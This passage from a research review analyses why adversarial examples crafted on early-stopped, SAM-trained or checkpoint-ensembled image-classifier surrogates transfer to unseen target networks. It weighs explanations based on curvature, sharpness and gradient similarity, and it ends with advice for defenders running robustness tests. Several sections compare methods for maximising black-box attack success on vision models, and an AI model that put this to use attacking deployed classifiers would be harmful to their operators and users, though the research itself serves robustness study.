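The feature explanation predicts a smaller late-training decline in transferability without batch normalization, because the layer seems to let networks learn non-robust features. On ordinary data, gradient similarity was higher throughout training without batch normalization, but it fell in both networks, so some decline would still be possible. If late surrogates get worse because the learning-rate cut lets SGD settle into a narrow region of the loss, removing batch normalization might not prevent the decline. Combining early stopping with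 the removal of batch normalization would help test whether both work by keeping out non-robust features. If they do, stopping an unnormalized surrogate early should add little.

Such a test would show almost nothing on CIFAR-10 at Benz and colleagues' settings, because adversarial examples from the fully trained ResNet18 without normalization already fool most targets nearly every time. It would need a smaller perturbation limit, such as Gubri and colleagues' 4/255.

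Another difficulty is the learning rate. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Galloway and colleagues started their normalized VGGs at 0.1 but their unnormalized ones at 0.01. Without normalization they could train nothing deeper than a VGG13, and one of ten VGG13 runs failed. A low starting rate can itself reduce transfer, so comparing networks trained at different rates would confuse its effect with that of normalization. *Fixup Initialization* (2019) avoids this problem by rescaling a residual network's starting weights so that the network trains without normalization at the same learning rate and converges as fast. Benz and colleagues found almost no difference in clean accuracy between Fixup and batch normalization, and the normalized network had lower gradient similarity. A Fixup surrogate would therefore also remove the accuracy objection, but Benz and colleagues did not test its transferability.

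Fixup might produce a steeper decline if late surrogates get worse by overfitting. On ImageNet, Fixup networks reached much lower training error than normalized ones and overfitted more. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) suggests the opposite. In its experiments with ResNet18 and ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 with some labels corrupted, batch, layer, group and instance normalization all increased memorization compared with no normalization. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because fitting correctly labelled images is a different task from memorizing wrong labels, but they make the curve hard to predict.

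The stored averages could also affect the timing, because they lag behind the weights while the learning rate is high and the weights change quickly, and can catch up after the rate is cut. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such a lag can matter in reinforcement learning, where an agent learned better the more closely the stored values followed those of the current batch. With $m = 0.1$, about 90% of a stored average comes from the latest 22 batches, a small part of a CIFAR-10 epoch, so the effect on a surrogate is probably minor. Recomputing the averages for each checkpoint before attacking would show whether the lag matters and would take little compute.

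### Modern architectures

Layer normalization is standard in vision transformers and in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows from their design. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) found that ConvNeXt networks were the best surrogates among the normally trained models it compared. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that attacks from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3 succeeded far more often than attacks in the opposite direction. Networks with layer normalization can evidently be strong surrogates, but they differ from older networks in so many ways that these comparisons can't isolate the effect of layer normalization.

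*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to separating the components. It measures how often adversarial examples made on one of 69 ImageNet networks fooled the others, and estimates how much each of 13 design choices contributed to the differences. All the networks had between 79% and 83% clean accuracy, which limits the influence of accuracy. The basic type of architecture mattered most, and normalization mattered about as much as the design of the input layer.

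Grouping the networks by mutual transfer placed a ResNet-50 with group normalization among the ResNets that use batch normalization, and the normalization-free NF-ResNet-50 in a different group. This fits the idea that removing normalization changes a network more than replacing it does. However, the networks grouped with NF-ResNet-50 typically take larger input images, which could account for part of the separation. The mutual transfer score also averages both directions of attack, so it can't show which of two networks is the better surrogate.

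More recent surrogate studies have not filled the gap. *Defense That Attacks* varied architecture, training type and capacity, but not normalization. Removing normalization from transformers no longer reduces accuracy. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced each normalization layer with the function $\tanh(\alpha x)$, where $\alpha$ is learned, and matched or exceeded the normalized versions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, report 82.3% accuracy for a vision transformer with layer normalization, 82.5% with the tanh function and 82.8% with a related function of their own. Neither paper includes transfer attacks, but such closely matched networks would allow a test of normalization in the surrogate without the accuracy gap that complicates Benz and colleagues' ResNet50 comparison.

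## Loss curvature, sharpness and gradient similarity

The feature explanation concerns what a surrogate has learned. Two other explanations concern the shape of its loss, and they are easy to confuse because they use similar terms. The loss depends on both the image and the weights, so it can be viewed as a surface over possible images, which an attack climbs, or over possible weights, which training descends.

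Miller and Vosoughi explain why early checkpoints work well as surrogates partly by the curvature of the loss with respect to the input image, which they found to be lower partway through training. Gubri and colleagues explain it by the shape of the loss with respect to the weights, where they think a fully trained network sits in a deep, narrow minimum. A network's loss can be smooth over images and sharp over weights, or the reverse, so evidence for one explanation does not automatically support the other.

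### Gradient similarity

A transfer attack works only if raising the surrogate's loss also raises the target's. At the start of the attack, this depends on whether the two loss gradients point the same way. Miller and Vosoughi measure this with the average cosine between them:

$$\text{Similarity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g_s^i\cdot g_t^i}{\lVert g_s^i\rVert_2\,\lVert g_t^i\rVert_2}.$$

Here $g_s^i$ and $g_t^i$ are the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss on the $i$-th clean test image, each written as one long vector. A small step along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's loss by the cosine times the increase from an equally long step along the target's own gradient, so a cosine of 0.2 gives a fifth of the white-box increase.

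For all 25 pairs of surrogate and target architectures on CIFAR-10, post-attack accuracy tended to be lower at surrogate epochs with higher gradient similarity. The correlations were strongest with MobileNetV2 as the surrogate, between −0.95 and −0.99, so similarity accounts for at least 90% of the variation in transfer. With the other four surrogates they were between −0.53 and −0.84, so similarity accounts for 28% to 71% of the variation.

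MobileNetV2 also gained the least from early stopping of any surrogate. Something other than similarity must therefore affect transfer in the four architectures where early checkpoints help most.

The timing supports the same conclusion. Gradient similarity spiked after the learning-rate cut at epoch 30, when transfer improved, but for many pairs it didn't fall appreciably after transfer peaked. Similarity can therefore help explain why a surrogate gets better after the cut, but in those pairs it can't explain why the surrogate then gets worse.

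The measure is limited because it compares gradients only at the clean image. An iterative attack computes a new gradient at every step, and the two networks' gradients may be similar at the start but differ a few steps later. How soon they can differ depends on how fast the surrogate's gradient changes.

### Curvature around the image

Input-space curvature is the rate at which the loss gradient changes as the image changes. Computing it exactly requires second derivatives for every pair of pixel values, so Miller and Vosoughi use a finite-difference estimate, following a 2019 method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. In its general form, such an estimate compares the gradients at two nearby images:

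$$\text{curvature} \approx \frac{\lVert \nabla_x J(x+hz,\,y)-\nabla_x J(x,\,y)\rVert}{h},$$

where $z$ is a direction of length 1 and $h$ a small distance. Miller and Vosoughi average the size of the result over a random subset of test images for each epoch. They don't state which direction and distance they used.

A highly curved surrogate has more local peaks within the attacker's reach, and many of them may not exist in the target. For example, if the loss rises along some direction with an initial slope of 0.2, and the slope falls by 30 per unit of distance, the attack reaches a peak after $0.2/30 \approx 0.007$, well inside a perturbation limit of 0.05. If the slope fell by only 3 per unit, the peak would be 0.067 away, and the attack could keep climbing in the same direction until it reached the limit.

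For all of the five surrogates except MobileNetV2, curvature had a local minimum at the epoch that transferred best. In all five, curvature at the best epoch was well below its value at the end of training. Lower curvature than the finished network is therefore not enough to give a large advantage. ResNet18 had the lowest curvature at every epoch and was the best surrogate on CIFAR-10.

Miller and Vosoughi used momentum to check whether their curvature estimate reflects local peaks. Momentum helps an attack get past local peaks, so MI-FGSM should have the largest advantage over I-FGSM on the most curved surrogates. For each surrogate, they measured the correlation between curvature and this advantage across epochs, and the average was 0.86.

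The paper defines this advantage as the target's accuracy on MI-FGSM images minus its accuracy on I-FGSM images, which is negative when MI-FGSM is better. The positive correlation supports the paper's argument only if the subtraction is the other way round, as the ResNet18 results suggest it is. In those results, MI-FGSM clearly beat I-FGSM with the fully trained surrogate, but the two were almost equal at the best intermediate epoch, where curvature was much lower.

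The near-tie also exposes a weakness in the check, because both attacks succeed about 97% of the time at that epoch and momentum has almost no room to improve. Momentum's advantage would shrink at the best epochs whether the surrogate was good because of low curvature or for some other reason. Repeating the comparison at a smaller perturbation limit would leave more room for a difference.

The curvature estimate also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten makes the curvature ten times larger, but I-FGSM produces the same images because it uses only the signs of the gradient. The loss usually falls sharply at a learning-rate cut, so some of the drop in curvature then could reflect smaller gradients rather than a less curved surface.

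This objection is less of a problem for the later rise in curvature. Validation loss in these runs was lowest near the end of training, and a falling loss would tend to reduce the estimate, yet curvature went up. Local input gradient similarity, the measure Benz and colleagues used, doesn't depend on scale because it compares only gradient directions. It fell during ordinary training, which fits a surface that becomes less regular.

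### Combining similarity and curvature

Miller and Vosoughi then fitted a linear regression that predicts post-attack accuracy from gradient similarity, its square, curvature and a separate constant for each surrogate architecture. They added the squared term because the errors showed a curved pattern without it. The regression explains 68% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.68$), and both similarity and curvature are significant predictors at $p < 0.001$.

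The architecture constants explain part of that 68%, and Miller and Vosoughi don't report how well the model would do without curvature. The coefficient sizes don't show which factor matters more, because similarity runs from −1 to 1 and curvature has different units. The significance levels are probably too optimistic, because checkpoints from neighbouring epochs of one run are too similar to count as independent observations.

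The regression is also hard to apply to early stopping because its data cover all of training, including the first few epochs, when networks have learned little and transfer badly. It can fit well just by separating those epochs from the rest. An attacker cares about the difference between a good checkpoint at epoch 32 and a worse one at epoch 85, and a regression on only the epochs after the first cut would better test what causes that difference.

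Even so, the two factors can be combined into a plausible explanation. After the cut, the surrogate's gradients align better with those of other networks, and its loss becomes smoother around the images. Later, most of the alignment remains, but the loss becomes more curved, and attacks increasingly end at loss peaks that only the surrogate has.

### Sharpness around the weights

Gubri and colleagues turned to the other surface. Weight-space sharpness is how fast the training loss rises when one changes the weights slightly. One common definition takes the worst change within a small radius $\rho$:

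$$\max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le\rho} L(w+e) - L(w).$$

Near a minimum, this rise depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Moving the weights by a small vector $e$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}e^\top H e$. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues, is proportional to the average curvature over all directions.

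In a network with two weights and Hessian eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1, a move of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 in the steep direction and by 0.0005 in the flat one. The trace is 10.1, and the average rise over all directions is about 0.025. Two networks can have the same largest eigenvalue but very different traces, for example if one has a single steep direction and the other has thousands.

Gubri and colleagues estimated both quantities after every epoch of their standard CIFAR-10 run, using 1,000 random training images, and repeated the run three times. Both fell abruptly at each of the two learning-rate cuts, when transferability jumped. In the following epochs, training loss kept falling while sharpness slowly rose and transferability declined. They did not repeat the measurement on ImageNet.

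The drops fit their picture of SGD bouncing across a valley while the learning rate is high and descending into it after the rate is cut. They think that with more training the weights settle into a deep hole in the valley floor, where the network's representation is too specific to the surrogate for its adversarial images to transfer well.

### Crossing the valley and descending it

To see how the learning rate produces this behaviour, take a single direction in which the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\lambda u^2$, where $u$ is the distance from the valley floor and $\lambda$ the eigenvalue. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

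$$u \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,u.$$

If $\lambda = 15$, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor of −0.5, so each step carries the weights past the minimum to the opposite slope. A rate of 0.01 gives a factor of 0.85, so the weights move steadily down the same side.

Under this formula, the distance shrinks only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 at 0.01. Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore lets the network stay in regions up to ten times as sharp. This could explain why sharpness rises slowly after a cut, and why transferability never declined in the run at a constant 0.1. The formula is a simplification, because momentum and the noise from small batches change the exact thresholds.

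Gubri and colleagues used the α-quantity, a diagnostic that Schneider and colleagues proposed in 2021, to test for the change from crossing to descending. For one SGD update, it fits a parabola to the loss along the step direction, allowing for measurement noise. An α near zero means the step landed near the parabola's lowest point, and a positive α means the step overshot it.

They computed α at every fourth update in the five best epochs for transferability, 50 to 54, and in the five epochs before the first cut, 45 to 49, which gave about 490 values in each group. The average was higher before the cut, with a p-value below $2.2\times10^{-16}$ in a one-sided Welch test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. A comparison around the second cut gave a p-value of 0.0044. Both p-values were below 0.005, the threshold they set because they ran two tests.

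This confirms that the network overshoots less after the cut, which steps ten times shorter would almost guarantee. It supports the first half of the account, in which the weights stop crossing the valley. It does not test the second half, in which they fall into a sharp hole, because the test stops at epoch 54, before most of the decline.

### Training that avoids sharp regions

So far the evidence is that sharpness and transferability change at about the same times. A stronger test is to change the sharpness deliberately. If sharp minima make fully trained surrogates transfer poorly, an optimizer that avoids them should produce a fully trained surrogate that transfers well.

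Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with two gradient computations per update. It first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill, and then uses the gradient from that worse position to update the original weights:

$$e_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert_2}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t+e_t).$$

Weight decay adds a further term. In a flat region the loss is nearly as low at $w_t+e_t$ as at $w_t$, so this procedure favours flat regions over narrow minima. Gubri and colleagues used the original setting, $\rho = 0.05$, with the same learning-rate schedule as for SGD.

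They also tried stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from several points of one SGD run. The averaged weights tend to lie in a flatter region of the loss surface than the weights from any one of those points. Their SWA surrogate averages the weights from the end of each epoch in the last quarter of training and then recomputes the batch normalization statistics.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
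|---|---|---|
| SGD, last epoch | 56.6% | 13.3% |
| SGD, best epoch (54 on CIFAR-10, 66 on ImageNet) | 67.7% | 14.5% |
| SWA | 60.5% | 15.2% |
| SAM, $\rho = 0.05$ | 77.3% | 18.7% |

The table gives average success rates over ten targets at a limit of 4/255. The SAM surrogates beat the best SGD epoch by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 points on ImageNet. In another comparison in the same paper, the early-stopped CIFAR-10 surrogate reached 70.2%, so figures for the same recipe can vary by a few points. That variation is too small to explain SAM's advantage on CIFAR-10.

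SWA is in some ways the more informative comparison, because it starts from the same SGD run. On CIFAR-10, averaging weights from the period after transferability had declined gave about a third of the gain from early stopping. On ImageNet, it gave slightly more than the full gain. Gubri and colleagues attribute the weaker CIFAR-10 result to SWA staying in the region that SGD has already reached, whereas SAM can end up in a different one.

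Another averaged surrogate, which appears in Gubri's thesis and in his paper with Cordy and Le Traon, supports this reading. Gubri trained a finished ImageNet ResNet-50 for ten more epochs at a high learning rate of 0.1 and averaged the weights from those epochs. This surrogate's success rates average 38.7% over the ten targets, compared with 20.8% for ordinary SWA and 20.0% for the early-stopped ResNet-50. SWA also averages weights, so averaging alone can't explain why the new surrogate does better. Raising the learning rate again seems to move the network out of the region where ordinary training left it.

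### Why the intervention doesn't settle the cause

These experiments make it likely that sharpness, or something correlated with it, affects how well a fully trained surrogate transfers. They are weaker evidence that sharpness causes the early peak. SAM's surrogate transfers much better than the best SGD checkpoint, so SAM must do more than prevent the late decline.

Higher clean accuracy is unlikely to explain why SAM surrogates transfer better. At the default setting, SAM raised clean accuracy from 94.5% to 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.8% to 70.3% on ImageNet, but Gubri and colleagues found that a larger neighbourhood improves transfer further while lowering clean accuracy. They report no Hessian measurements for the SAM surrogates, so it is unclear how much flatter these networks were than the SGD ones.

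Researchers also disagree about how to interpret sharpness measures, and Gubri and colleagues call the link between sharpness and ordinary generalization controversial. One reason is that rescaling a network's weights can change the Hessian of the loss without changing the network's outputs. For example, a tiny network might have output $a\cdot\max(0, bx)$ and be trained to return 1 when $x = 1$, with loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. The weights $a = b = 1$ fit perfectly, and so do $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. The two networks give the same output for every input, so an attacker would compute the same adversarial images on both. But the trace of the Hessian is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second.

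Hessian sharpness therefore can't determine transferability by itself. Weight scale is less of a problem within one training run, because it doesn't change suddenly at a learning-rate cut, but it could still affect the slow rise in sharpness afterwards. A batch normalization layer cancels the scale of the weights before it, so if weight decay gradually shrinks them, sharpness rises without any change in what the network computes.

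Results with ASAM, an adaptive variant of SAM that adjusts the neighbourhood to the scale of the weights, address this objection. Adversarial examples from ASAM surrogates also transferred better than those from early-stopped SGD on both datasets, so the benefit of avoiding sharp regions is not just a side effect of how large the weights are.

Gubri and colleagues also tested whether any strong regularization, meaning any pressure during training towards simpler solutions, would work as well as SAM. They trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 with seven strengths of weight decay, from 0.000005 to 0.005. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the best strength was the one they had used for the targets. For the smaller ResNet-18, lighter weight decay worked better, perhaps because it lets a small network imitate the larger targets more closely. Stronger weight decay did not help, so SAM's advantage does not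 come from strong regularization in general. But they did not measure how weight decay changed sharpness, so the result does not show that sharpness is the cause.

### Trading smoothness against similarity

SAM may also help through gradient similarity. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied how different ways of training a surrogate affect its smoothness and its similarity to the target. They measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the input image, averaged over images, where a smaller eigenvalue means a smoother model. They measure similarity with the same cosine as Miller and Vosoughi.

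They prove a lower bound on the probability that an adversarial image transfers. The bound increases with the surrogate's smoothness and with the gradient similarity $S$. The similarity enters through the term $\sqrt{2-2S}$, which is the distance between the two gradients after scaling both to length 1. A higher lower bound doesn't guarantee a higher success rate, so they use the theorem as a guide and test both factors experimentally.

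They started from the observation that a little adversarial training improves a surrogate but a lot makes it worse. They trained networks against perturbations of increasing size and measured the smoothness of the loss and gradient similarity. Small perturbations made the loss much smoother and reduced gradient similarity only slightly. Larger ones added little smoothness, because the loss was already smooth, but similarity kept falling. Transferability accordingly rose and then fell as the perturbations grew.

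They attribute the decline in similarity to training the surrogate on adversarial images, which follow a different distribution from the ordinary images the target trained on. Data augmentation had a similar effect. Strong CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, raised a CIFAR-10 surrogate's test accuracy from 94.4% to 95.9%, but its attack success rate against a ResNet50 at 4/255 fell from 54.3% to 13.5%.

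Smoothness alone is not enough for transferability either. Zhang and colleagues compared SAM with input gradient regularization, which directly penalizes large gradients of the loss with respect to the image, and input Jacobian regularization, which does the same for the network's outputs. Both produced much smoother networks than SAM. The table gives each method's success rates from a ResNet18 surrogate on CIFAR-10 at 4/255.

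| Surrogate training | ResNet50 target | VGG16 target | Inception-v3 target | DenseNet121 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 42.3% | 53.6% | 70.7% |
| Input gradient regularization | 62.3% | 55.6% | 56.5% | 63.7% |
| Input Jacobian regularization | 74.2% | 65.8% | 72.6% | 84.1% |
| SAM | 76.1% | 64.3% | 74.5% | 88.5% |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | 83.1% | 70.1% | 79.4% | 91.5% |

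Input gradient regularization made the loss much smoother than ordinary training did, but it made the surrogate worse against DenseNet121. SAM did better against all four targets. Gradient similarity may explain the difference. The similarity between an ordinarily trained ResNet18 and VGG16 was 0.141. SAM raised it to 0.196, while input gradient regularization left it at 0.139.

The order changed on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where both input penalties generally beat SAM. Combining SAM with one of the penalties gave the best results overall on both datasets, as expected if the methods improve different factors.

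Zhang and colleagues suggest that SAM aligns gradients because it behaves like an average over many possible networks, so attacking one SAM network resembles attacking several ordinary ones. They call this explanation speculative. If it is right, averaging could equally explain part of the effect that Gubri and colleagues attribute to avoiding sharp holes.

The relative importance of gradient similarity and smoothness depends on the perturbation limit. For a ResNet50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlation between gradient similarity and success rate fell from 0.91 at 4/255 to 0.76 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and success rate rose from 0.54 to 0.75. The initial direction matters most when the attack can move only a short distance, but over a longer distance the gradient also has to keep its direction.

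The two main studies of early checkpoints use different perturbation limits. Gradient similarity should matter more, relative to curvature, at Gubri and colleagues' smaller limit than at Miller and Vosoughi's larger one. Miller and Vosoughi found that similarity stays high after the peak, but because of this difference, their finding may not explain the decline that Gubri and colleagues saw. Nobody has published gradient similarities for Gubri and colleagues' runs.

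Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 surrogates for 200 epochs and fine-tuned their ImageNette surrogates for 50, both with cosine decay, and compared only the final networks. Their trade-off between smoothness and similarity therefore concerns the choice of training method and need not hold within a single run. In Miller and Vosoughi's data, both factors seem to improve together after the first cut.

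Loss curvature may explain why the transferability of robust surrogates doesn't peak midway through training. Adversarial training keeps the loss smooth around the images, so there may be no late rise in curvature to reduce transferability.

### How the two surfaces are connected

The surfaces over images and over weights are not independent. In a fully connected first layer with weight matrix $W$, changing the image by $\delta$ has the same effect as changing the weights:

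$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)x.$$

If the loss on an image barely changes under small changes in $W$, it also barely changes under the corresponding changes in the image. The link is looser in practice. Convolutional layers reuse the same filters across the image, so changes to the filters can't reproduce every possible change to the image. Sharpness is also averaged over many training images, so it can be low even when the loss on some of them is sensitive to small changes in $W$.

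Gubri's thesis proposes a more specific connection, the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis, in which the loss surfaces of surrogate and target have similar peaks in slightly different places. An adversarial image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may then miss the corresponding peak of the target's, while an image on a broad peak is more likely to be high on both. In his experiments, surrogates whose loss was flatter with respect to the weights produced adversarial images around which the loss was also flatter with respect to the image. Miller and Vosoughi instead measured curvature around the clean image.

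Other evidence suggests that the connection is weak. Zhang and colleagues found that penalties on the weights smoothed the loss over images only slightly, and that the effect was unstable. Gubri and colleagues tested the RAP attack, which looks for adversarial images whose neighbours also have a high loss. On ImageNet at 4/255, RAP raised the success rate from 17.8% to 26.2% with an ordinary ResNet-50 surrogate, and from 48.8% to 56.2% with a SAM surrogate trained on an enlarged neighbourhood. If flat weights had already produced flat adversarial images, RAP should have helped the SAM surrogate less, but the two gains are almost the same.

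None of these studies tracks curvature around the images, sharpness around the weights and gradient similarity at the same checkpoints. Doing so in a SAM run with the standard step schedule would help to distinguish between the explanations. If curvature around the images still rose after the learning-rate cut while transferability held steady, that would count against Miller and Vosoughi's explanation of the decline. Low curvature after the cut would suggest that SAM might preserve transferability by limiting curvature around the images.

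## Choosing one checkpoint or combining several

None of these explanations identifies which epoch's checkpoint to use, and an attacker can't test checkpoints on the target because the setting doesn't allow queries. The attacker can instead test them on other networks and use the best one, or craft adversarial examples against many checkpoints at once.

### Scoring every epoch without the target

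Gubri and colleagues computed 1,000 adversarial images on the surrogate after each training epoch, starting from pictures that they kept out of the final evaluation. They tested these images on a group of validation models, which are networks other than the ten targets, and used the epoch with the highest average success rate:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j(t).$$

Here $s_j(t)$ is the share of epoch $t$'s images that fool validation model $j$, and $m$ is the number of validation models. The selected epochs were 54 of 150 on CIFAR-10 and 66 of 90 on ImageNet. Choosing the epoch by its success against the ten targets would mean querying them, which the threat model forbids.

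The method depends on the validation models resembling the unknown target. The nine validation models on CIFAR-10 included a VGG11 and a VGG16, and the targets included a VGG13 and a VGG19. The eight on ImageNet included two vision transformers, as did the targets. An attacker facing an unfamiliar type of network has less reason to trust the chosen epoch, at least on ImageNet, where the best epoch differed between targets. Epoch 66 suits targets that peaked after the second learning-rate cut better than those that peaked after the first. On CIFAR-10 the peaks are so close together that the choice of validation models hardly matters.

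Scoring also adds computation. With the study's default 50-step attack, scoring 150 epochs on 1,000 images each takes 7.5 million gradient computations, as many as training for 150 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Scoring every epoch therefore roughly doubles the total computation on CIFAR-10, but adds only about 4% on ImageNet, which has a much larger training set. The attacker can avoid most of this extra computation by scoring only the epochs after each learning-rate cut, but still needs the validation models and has to train past the peak to know that it has passed.

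### What early stopping gains for its cost

Gubri and colleagues compared the early-stopped surrogate with other ways of training a ResNet-50. Success rates are averages over ten targets at a perturbation limit of 4/255, and training compute is the number of gradient computations relative to a full SGD run.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 | Cost | ImageNet | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained (last epoch) | 56.06% | 1 | 17.81% | 1 |
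| Early-stopped | 70.16% | 0.36 | 19.97% | 0.77 |
| SWA | 60.26% | 1.00 | 20.83% | 1.00 |
| Slight adversarial training | 62.45% | 8 | 49.74% | 4 |
| SAM, large neighbourhood | 85.50% | 2 | 48.75% | 2 |
| LookSAM, large neighbourhood | 77.49% | 1.22 | 34.92% | 1.23 |

The compute figures for early stopping leave out the scoring and the validation models, so they apply to an attacker who already knows the right epoch. The ImageNet figure also looks slightly too high, since 66 of 90 epochs is 0.73 of a run. Slight adversarial training takes a lot of compute because every update first runs a small attack, with seven steps on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. SAM needs two gradients per update. After the first three epochs, LookSAM recomputes the extra gradient only at every fifth update.

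Early stopping is the only method listed that takes less compute than ordinary training, and on CIFAR-10 it beats a method that takes 22 times as much. But SAM adds another 15 points for about one extra training run, and LookSAM adds seven for much less compute. An attacker who trains one surrogate and uses it on many images has little reason to avoid the extra run. Early stopping suits an attacker who already has saved checkpoints or can't change the training procedure.

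On ImageNet the case for early stopping is weak. It gains about two points, while slight adversarial training and SAM each gain more than 30. Randomly resizing the image at each attack step also helps more than early stopping. It raised the fully trained ResNet-50's average from 17.8% to 47.0% with no extra training or gradients. Gubri and colleagues combined such attacks with the fully trained and SAM surrogates but not with the early-stopped one, so it is unclear whether early stopping would still gain about two points with them.

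Success rates vary by target in ways the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, early stopping helped most against the networks that were hardest to fool. It raised the success rate from 26.3% to 44.3% against VGG19, but only from 81.2% to 87.8% against another ResNet-50. On ImageNet, slight adversarial training and SAM have similar averages, but SAM was better against a ResNet-50 (85.7% against 76.3%) and much worse against ViT-B/16 (4.0% against 17.4%). Slight adversarial training is therefore the better choice for an attacker who suspects that the target is a transformer.

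Gubri and colleagues also tuned SAM's neighbourhood size on validation models. They report the chosen size as 0.3 in the main text but 0.4 in the appendix, compared with the usual 0.05.

### Early checkpoints in robustness tests

Miller and Vosoughi warn that tests of a network's resistance to transfer attacks understate the risk if they use only fully trained surrogates. Researchers had often trained a second copy of the network with the same architecture and procedure and attacked from that copy, assuming that no surrogate could be more dangerous. Miller and Vosoughi report that undertrained surrogates, even ones with a different architecture, cut post-attack accuracy by more than 75% compared with this supposed worst case.

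Their ImageNet results support a narrower version of the warning. The table compares the traditional test with early checkpoints by post-attack accuracy under MI-FGSM. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Target | Same architecture, fully trained | Same architecture, early | Best early checkpoint of another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 4.43% | 2.06% | 4.52% (SENet18) |
| SENet18 | 5.63% | 2.53% | 2.33% (ResNet18) |
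| MobileNetV2 | 4.55% | 5.29% | 11.25% (DenseNet121) |
| GoogLeNet | 18.10% | 10.09% | 18.21% (DenseNet121) |
| DenseNet121 | 8.48% | 2.56% | 12.55% (ResNet18) |

An early checkpoint of a different architecture beat the traditional test only for SENet18, although it came very close for ResNet18 and GoogLeNet. Early checkpoints of the target's own architecture were stronger surrogates than the fully trained copy for every target except MobileNetV2. A defender knows their own architecture, so the obvious improvement is to save the copy's weights after each epoch and report the lowest accuracy over all of them, which adds no training. Vivek and colleagues did this in 2018 with a network's own checkpoints.

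For adversarially trained networks, other robust networks are more dangerous surrogates than early checkpoints, which gave no advantage against these targets. *Defense That Attacks* warns that widespread adversarial training could give attackers many strong surrogates. Defenders testing their own network should try several robust surrogates, because white-box robustness does not reliably predict which is strongest. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* uses the model in the middle of its robustness ranking as the default surrogate.

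### Attacking many checkpoints at once

An ensemble attack averages the loss gradients of several surrogates at each step, so that the image moves in directions that raise the loss of all the surrogates together. The usual version needs several trained networks, preferably with different architectures. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the ensemble from checkpoints of a single training run.

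Their reasoning resembles the feature explanation. A network first learns what the task requires, which other networks also learn, and later learns details specific to its training images and architecture. They don't measure either kind of knowledge. Instead they use the accuracy gap, the difference between training and validation accuracy at checkpoint $t$:

$$\mathrm{gap}_t = \mathrm{acc}^{\text{train}}_t - \mathrm{acc}^{\text{val}}_t.$$

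A large gap indicates overfitting. The gap determines a weight for each of the $N$ checkpoints,

$$p_t = \frac{e^{-k\cdot\mathrm{gap}_t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-k\cdot\mathrm{gap}_i}},$$

where $k$ controls how strongly a larger gap counts against a checkpoint. Li and colleagues set $k = 1$.

A network that has learned nothing also has no gap, so choosing by the gap alone would favour the first epochs. The method therefore discards checkpoints whose validation accuracy is below 60% of the final value. For a ResNet-18 that ends at 70% on ImageNet, the threshold is 42%. The method then takes the remaining checkpoints in order of weight until their weights add up to 98%. The attack is I-FGSM, except that each step uses the sign of the gradient averaged over the selected checkpoints.

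To select a checkpoint this way, an attacker needs only two accuracies per epoch, which training scripts usually log, and no validation models or trial attacks. The attacker can also use this method with any learning-rate schedule, because it doesn't depend on a learning-rate cut.

### The units of the accuracy gap

The paper doesn't specify whether the gap is in percentage points or a fraction. This choice greatly changes the weights, for example when three checkpoints have gaps of 2, 5 and 10 percentage points and $k = 1$.

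| Accuracy gap | Weight if measured in points | Weight if measured as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points (0.02) | 0.952 | 0.346 |
| 5 points (0.05) | 0.047 | 0.335 |
| 10 points (0.10) | 0.0003 | 0.319 |

If the gap is measured in percentage points, each additional point multiplies a checkpoint's weight by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, so a few checkpoints hold almost all of the total weight. If it is measured as a fraction, the weights are nearly equal, and the 98% cut would remove almost nothing.

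The results imply that the gaps are measured in percentage points, not fractions. Li and colleagues report that the top 40 checkpoints hold nearly 100% of the weight. If they saved one checkpoint per epoch for 100 epochs, gaps measured as fractions couldn't produce this. Even if 40 checkpoints had no gap and the other 60 had the largest possible gap of 1, the top 40 would hold only $40/(40 + 60e^{-1})$, or 64%, of the weight.

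The printed formula and the accompanying description select checkpoints differently, which matters for reproducing the method. The formula keeps checkpoints only while their total weight is at most 98%, so in the example in points it would keep just the checkpoint with the smallest gap. The description adds checkpoints until the total reaches 98%, so it would keep two.

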